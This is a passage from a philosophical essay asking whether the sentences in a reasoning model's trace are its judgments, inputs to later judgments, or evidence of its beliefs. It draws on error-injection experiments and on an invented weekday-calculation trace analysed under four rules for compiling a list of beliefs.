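Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found a related gap in reasoning models between recognizing an unhelpful passage and rejecting it. Most of the models correctly classified a passage about photosynthesis as unhelpful for a question about polynomials. But when the team put such a passage at the start of a model's trace, so that it appeared to be the model's own reasoning, the model tended to continue from it, and its accuracy fell sharply. With short passages, larger models were often worse at recovering than smaller ones.

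### Errors the model corrects without saying so

Searching a trace only for words like "wait" would miss some corrections. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted simple arithmetic errors, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the traces of four reasoning models. In one case, an inserted error carried through to the end of the trace, which gave the answer as $20. The model then gave the correct answer, $18, without mentioning the mistake.

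On grade-school problems, the three distilled R1 models gave the right answer after a wrong trace in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the error within the trace in less than 6%. A small Qwen model corrected the error within the trace in 43% of cases and only in the final answer in another 20%.

The last line of the trace, which gave the answer as $20, is more simply read as an input the model rejected while the question was still open than as the model's judgment. If it had been a judgment, the model would have reversed it a moment later for no stated reason. This case is the best evidence here for something like the testimony route.

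However, the model might have solved the problem again while writing the final answer. The team tried to rule this out by hiding the question at that stage and, in a separate test, by making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Silent corrections still occurred. But a trace usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a model that reads "3 + 4 = 6" can add 3 and 4 again without seeing the question.

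Silent corrections were much rarer when the team hadn't inserted an error. They made up less than 2% of all cases, though this slightly understates the models' ability to recover, because the traces were usually right and there was little to correct. On the grade-school problems, the team's numbers imply that the models recovered from about 5% to 11% of their own wrong traces, still far below the rate for inserted errors. The two rates aren't entirely comparable, since a model's own mistake is more likely to involve something it can't do, whereas all the models can add 3 and 4. But the results suggest that in ordinary use the final answer nearly always follows the trace, whether the trace is right or wrong.

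### Why influence cannot separate a judgment from an input

These experiments are best at distinguishing reports from other trace sentences. If R1's answer to a recall question is predictable from the start and stays the same whatever it writes, its closing line is probably a report. If resampling a sentence changes the answer, as with the plan to convert a number to decimal, the sentence does more than report. The silent corrections more specifically show inputs that the model didn't accept.

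None of the results requires the constitutive reading, and it is hard to see how evidence of influence alone could. Suppose an experimenter changes "47 × 80 = 3,760" to "3,670" and the total changes from 4,042 to 3,952. On the input reading, the total changes because the model used the number in reaching a later judgment. On the constitutive reading, it changes because the original line was the judgment that the product is 3,760, and the experimenter replaced it. Both readings predict the same total. Similarly, changing either a witness's statement or the jury's verdict can change whether a defendant goes to prison, so we can't tell from the effect on the defendant which of them decided the case.

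Resampling avoids one difficulty, because the new line is the model's own and could be a judgment if any line could. But it still measures only how much the line affects what follows. A more useful experiment would keep the line fixed and vary how likely the model is to reject it, to test whether the question was still open after the line.

Tsui compared a model's activations when an error was its own with those when the same error was the user's, and found a direction that represents the difference. Shifting the activations toward the user's side made two models correct more of their own errors, while shifts in a random direction generally had little effect. So the same words can lead a model to rely on a claim or to reject it, depending on its internal state. A defender of the input reading could say that this state determines the result of a later check, but a defender of the constitutive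 reading could reply, as Munroe might, that the state is part of what makes a sentence a judgment.

Tsui made the shift at the last token of the error, while the model was still processing the line, so the result fits both answers. An experimenter could instead make the shift only when the model starts to use the number. If the model then rejected "3,760", something after the line would have controlled whether it relied on the product. Even this wouldn't prove that the question is normally still open at that point, because the shift might have reopened it.

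## A list of beliefs compiled from a reasoning trace

The sentences in a reasoning trace can look like a list of what the model came to believe. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) describes what a good list of this kind would contain. He proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would use the facts about an AI system's computation to keep a running record of its propositional attitudes. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts that move as a goal and then makes it.

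Every entry must record an attitude as well as its content. If a system is representing an earthquake, its developers will want to know whether it believes one has happened or is trying to cause one. A complete log would never end, because anyone who believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only active attitudes, such as judgments, or only the most important ones. Ideally, the log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. He expects the project to take decades.

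### Why a trace might or might not serve as the log

A reasoning trace looks like a shortcut to a list of beliefs because it is already in sentences. Other tools mostly don't provide sentences. A probe usually tests for one proposition, which researchers have to choose in advance, and they need to know when that proposition is true to train the probe. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into millions of simpler features, can find things nobody was looking for, but they are mostly single concepts. One trained on a Claude model had features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for just over half of London's boroughs. Knowing that the concepts of Australia and heat are both active doesn't show whether the model believes that Australia is hot. A trace can include the explicit statement that Australia is hot, and it sometimes includes goals and probabilities too.

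Chalmers nevertheless doubts that reasoning traces are enough to compile such a list. They often misstate why a model answered as it did, and they probably leave out important attitudes. They would also work only for models that use them to reason. If a developer made another model write a trace, it would play no part in that model's thinking, and there would be even less reason to expect the two to match.

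The worry about false accounts mostly treats the trace as a report. A report can be wrong because it is separate from what it describes, as a ship's log is separate from the voyage. If the sentences in a trace were themselves the model's judgments, the trace couldn't be wrong about those judgments, although it could still omit others and misdescribe the model's reasons. So we need to know whether the beliefs are the sentences or something separate that the sentences describe before we ask how accurate the trace is.

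### Fodor's sentences in the head

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are mental sentences. On his theory, to believe that polar bears are endangered is to have a mental sentence with that meaning playing the role of a belief. The same sentence could instead play the role of a fear or a supposition, depending on what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that Fodor required mental representations to affect behavior in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. For example, someone who has that sentence as a belief and wants to help endangered animals should tend to look for ways to help polar bears.

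The sentences in Fodor's theory belong to a language of thought, an inner code that people have before they learn to speak. He saw English as a means of communicating what the code already contains. On that version of the theory, no English line of a trace could be a belief, whatever its function. But Rothschild thinks there is little evidence that people have one such general code, and notes that even its recent defenders argue for several smaller ones. He also takes language models to show that a system can learn to reason in a natural language without first having such a code, which Fodor thought impossible. If Rothschild is right, an English sentence is at least a candidate for being a belief.

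To fill the role of a belief, a sentence in a reasoning trace would have to mean to the model roughly what it means in English. The model would have to write it in response to evidence or earlier conclusions, and drop it if the evidence went against it. The model would also have to use it as a premise wherever it was relevant, rather than merely suppose it. This last requirement is hard to meet, because a model may use a claim in some contexts but not in others. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, much as a believer would. But it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when it had to complete "Rome has a tower called".

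Sentences could meet these requirements to different degrees. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of the conditions for representing the world, though they think language models do much better.

### Eight lines about a weekday

Suppose a user tells a model that 1 March 2000 was a Wednesday, and asks what day of the week 1 March 2100 will be. The model writes this invented trace and then answers "Monday", which is correct:

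1. Each year moves the date on by one weekday, plus one more for each leap day.
2. At a guess, it's a Monday.
3. Suppose every fourth year is a leap year.
4. Then there are 25 leap days, and 100 + 25 = 125.
5. 125 is 6 more than a multiple of 7, so it's a Tuesday.
6. Wait, 2100 won't be a leap year.
7. So Tuesday was wrong, and there are only 24 leap days.
8. 124 is 5 more than a multiple of 7, so it's a Monday.

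Someone compiling a list of the model's beliefs could follow any of four rules:

- **Assertion rule:** every assertion in the trace is a belief token.
- **Reliance rule:** an assertion is a belief token only if the model later relies on it and doesn't withdraw it.
- **Evidence rule:** no sentence is a belief token, but sentences are evidence of what the model believes.
- **State rule:** no sentence is a belief token, because the text tokens carry the state of a computation, and their meaning to the model may differ from their English meaning.

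| Line | Claim | Assertion rule | Reliance rule | Evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One weekday per year, plus one per leap day | Belief | Belief | Good evidence |
| 2 | It's a Monday (guess) | Belief | No | Weak evidence |
| 4 | There are 25 leap days | Belief | No | Evidence of an "if" belief |
| 4 | 100 + 25 = 125 | Belief | Belief | Good evidence |
| 5 | 125 is 6 more than a multiple of 7 | Belief | Belief | Good evidence |
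| 5 | It's a Tuesday | Belief | No | Unclear |
| 6 | 2100 won't be a leap year | Belief | Belief | Good evidence |
| 7 | Tuesday was wrong | Belief | No | Good evidence |
| 7 | There are only 24 leap days | Belief | Belief | Good evidence |
| 8 | 124 is 5 more than a multiple of 7 | Belief | Belief | Good evidence |
| 8 | It's a Monday | Belief | Belief | Good evidence |
| None | 1 March 2000 was a Wednesday | No | No | Good evidence |

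The assertion rule gives eleven beliefs, the reliance rule seven, and the state rule none. Under the state rule, the English meaning of a line is also not a safe guide to what the model believes. The supposition in line 3 does not count as a belief under any of these rules.

### Where the lists differ

Under the assertion rule, the model at line 5 believes both that the day is a Monday and that it is a Tuesday, because it never withdrew its guess. A log could make this less contradictory by giving the guess a low credence, and on Munroe's account a guess that falls below the thinker's threshold of certainty isn't a judgment at all. But a model's credences are hard to measure. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that nobody knows how to infer a model's confidence in a proposition from the probability it gives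 a word. A model might give "Monday" a low probability at line 2 only because it was about to write "probably a Monday".

Lines 4 and 5 are harder to interpret. Chalmers points out that someone who supposes it is raining can conclude only that *if* it is raining, the match will be cancelled. Similarly, line 4 supports only the claim that there are 25 leap days if every fourth year is a leap year. Line 5 omits the "if", and the wording doesn't show whether the model had lost track of the condition or left it implicit. If the condition was implicit, the model never asserted that the day was a Tuesday, and in line 7 it withdrew a claim it hadn't made. So even the simplest rule requires the reader to interpret the trace.

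The reliance rule avoids the clash between Monday and Tuesday, but only by using what the model wrote later. If the software had cut the trace off after line 5 and the model had answered "Tuesday", that claim would have been on the list. The model's beliefs at line 5 shouldn't depend on what it wrote afterwards. Similarly, someone who walks to a shop and finds it closed still believed it was open when they set out.

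A better rule is to list a claim for as long as the model would rely on it when free to keep checking. If the rule instead asked what the model would rely on if it had to answer, the list would again include the guess, since a model that had to answer after line 2 would presumably say "Monday". To apply the better rule, an experimenter could run the model many times from the end of line 5. If it nearly always went on to notice the problem with 2100, the question was still open, and "Tuesday" was never a belief. If it usually answered "Tuesday", then "Tuesday" probably was a belief, and the model changed its mind in this run.

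The rule also requires actual reliance, which can differ from the reliance the text suggests. Millière and Buckner compare a trace with a person's scratchpad proof, where each written step is a key part of the input to the next. They warn that this may not be true of a model, as the experiments with altered and mismatched traces suggest. Line 8 seems to depend on line 7, but the model might have computed 24 internally and written both lines from that.

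On the evidence rule, the list can include beliefs that aren't written in the trace. To get from "5 more than a multiple of 7" to "Monday", the model has to count from Wednesday, which appears only in the user's message. It also has to add 100 and 24. Chalmers worries about omissions like these. The list can also put beliefs in a different order from the one in which the model acquired them. The model had probably learned in training that 2100 isn't a leap year, so line 6 is evidence of a belief it already had when it wrote the supposition in line 3.

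To confirm any of this, the reader has to look beyond the trace, and the tools for that are still weak. Millière and Buckner describe four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for calling an internal state a belief. It should track the truth, be consistent with the model's other beliefs, be readable by the same method across different topics, and guide what the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular probes meant to detect whether a model regards a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they had been trained on.

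### What "24" means to the model

The state rule draws on the work of Levy and colleagues, and an experimenter can test it on a line like "there are only 24 leap days". Millière and Buckner say that theories of representation have converged on two main conditions. A state that represents something must carry information about it, and the system must use that information. They add that the state must also be capable of being wrong. Most theories explain this by what training or evolution selected the state to do.

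An experimenter could test whether "24" carries the right information by asking about 1 March 2092 instead and seeing whether the model writes "23", the correct number of leap days for that date. The experimenter could test how the model uses the number by changing "24" to "23" in the original trace and letting the model continue. If the model treated "23" as the number of leap days, it would add 23 to 100, find that 123 is 4 more than a multiple of 7, and answer "Sunday". A model that did this consistently, with other numbers too, would be using the digits in their ordinary sense.

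The state rule would then lose most of its appeal for lines that pass these tests. It would still be a sensible default for traces that fail them or are untested. But passing the tests wouldn't make a line a belief. If the model had written "suppose there are 24 leap days", changing the number would have had the same effect on the answer.

### Where philosophers locate a model's beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein look for a model's beliefs in its activations rather than in the text it produces, and they argue that activations represent the world. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and when researchers altered the activations, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. Other work suggests that the model chooses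 moves using thousands of separate rules of thumb, so its grasp of the game may be less unified than the probe results suggest.

They leave open whether such representations amount to beliefs. They think the most serious obstacle is that models may behave quite differently when a user slightly rewords a question, whereas a belief should guide behavior consistently. One possible reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the beliefs are stable but the model's outputs don't always express them. The first reply fits a log that starts over with each trace. The second makes every trace a less reliable guide to what the model believes, which counts against the assertion rule in particular.

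Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that if models think at all, they probably do so only by association. An association is a link through which one thought brings on another, and reasons can't break it. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, will still feel sick at the smell even after learning that the real cause was poison in the sauce. The link weakens if they smell the fish many times without getting sick, or come to connect it with something pleasant. The three philosophers think training changes models in the same two ways. If a model has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously", training on enough text in which other words follow "sleep" will weaken the connection.

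Conversation is harder for them to explain. If a user points out that 2100 isn't a leap year and the model corrects its answer, the model seems to have responded to a reason. They reply that a fact can be the model's reason only if the model believes it, that a model's beliefs are in its weights, and that the weights don't change during a chat. Their argument is about what users write, but it would also apply to line 6, in which case the "so" in line 8 wouldn't mark an inference.

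This argument depends on the claim that beliefs have to be in the weights. Gottlieb and colleagues cite Chalmers for it, but he puts only standing attitudes in the weights. He puts active attitudes, including judgments, in the activations, which change with every token. Goldstein and Levinstein also think a model can update its beliefs within a conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues concede that learning from context doesn't look much like association. The step from line 6 to line 7 doesn't look much like it either. The number of leap days falls by exactly one because exactly one year has dropped out.

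Rothschild's view gives the most support for putting trace sentences on the list, because it holds that a model reasons in English. However, he sets aside whether models have mental states. He uses "reasoning" to mean drawing sensible inferences "in the mechanical sense of spitting them out", and line 8 qualifies whether or not the model believes anything. His argument shows that a sentence could function as a belief without a more basic code behind it, but leaves open whether any sentence in a trace does.

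Other philosophers think a model can have beliefs even if nothing inside it resembles a sentence. Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever best makes sense of its behavior. Chalmers also denies that thought logging requires a language of thought, so a log might be accurate even if its entries didn't match separate parts of the model. Millière and Buckner describe a particularly strong view of this kind, defended by Cappelen and Dever, who argue that models have beliefs because people ordinarily and reliably say that models answer questions, and nobody can answer a question without having some beliefs. On this view, the answer "Monday" would be good evidence of belief even without a trace. Some skeptics, by contrast, think attributing beliefs to a language model is a mistake, or at best a useful fiction.

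Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a cautious version of the everyday practice of attributing beliefs to models. They think people have some reason to do this when a model behaves as if it has beliefs, unless there is a better explanation of the behavior. They limit this claim to states that don't require much, such as beliefs and desires, and urge more caution about conscious experience. A single failure doesn't necessarily defeat the attribution. For example, models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but this may be because they take in the word as a few chunks rather than letter by letter.

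This suits the evidence rule better than the others. The reader can treat the trace and the answer as evidence of belief, and revise the list if the model answers "Tuesday" when someone rewords the question. The rule's weakness is that two readers could compile different lists from the same eight lines, and at present they would often have no good way to tell which was right.

### Which rules the input reading permits

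On the input reading, a trace sentence only helps to cause a later judgment. This is incompatible with the assertion rule, under which the model judges that the day is a Tuesday simply by writing that it is. The input reading is compatible with the evidence rule, because an input to a judgment can be good evidence of the judgment that results. It is also compatible with the state rule, since line 7 could help to cause the right answer whatever "24" meant to the model.

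The input reading permits the reliance rule if the sentences that survive are supposed to be beliefs, but not if they are supposed to be judgments. Fodor's theory is about beliefs, and a sentence could come to play the role of a belief without ever having been a judgment. The model might write "there are only 24 leap days" as a proposal, accept it while working on line 8, and from then on use the stored sentence whenever it needed the number. The acceptance would be the judgment, and the stored sentence would be the belief. On the input reading, the belief would therefore enter the log at line 8, when the model accepted the sentence. On the constitutive reading, it would enter at line 7, when the model wrote the sentence.
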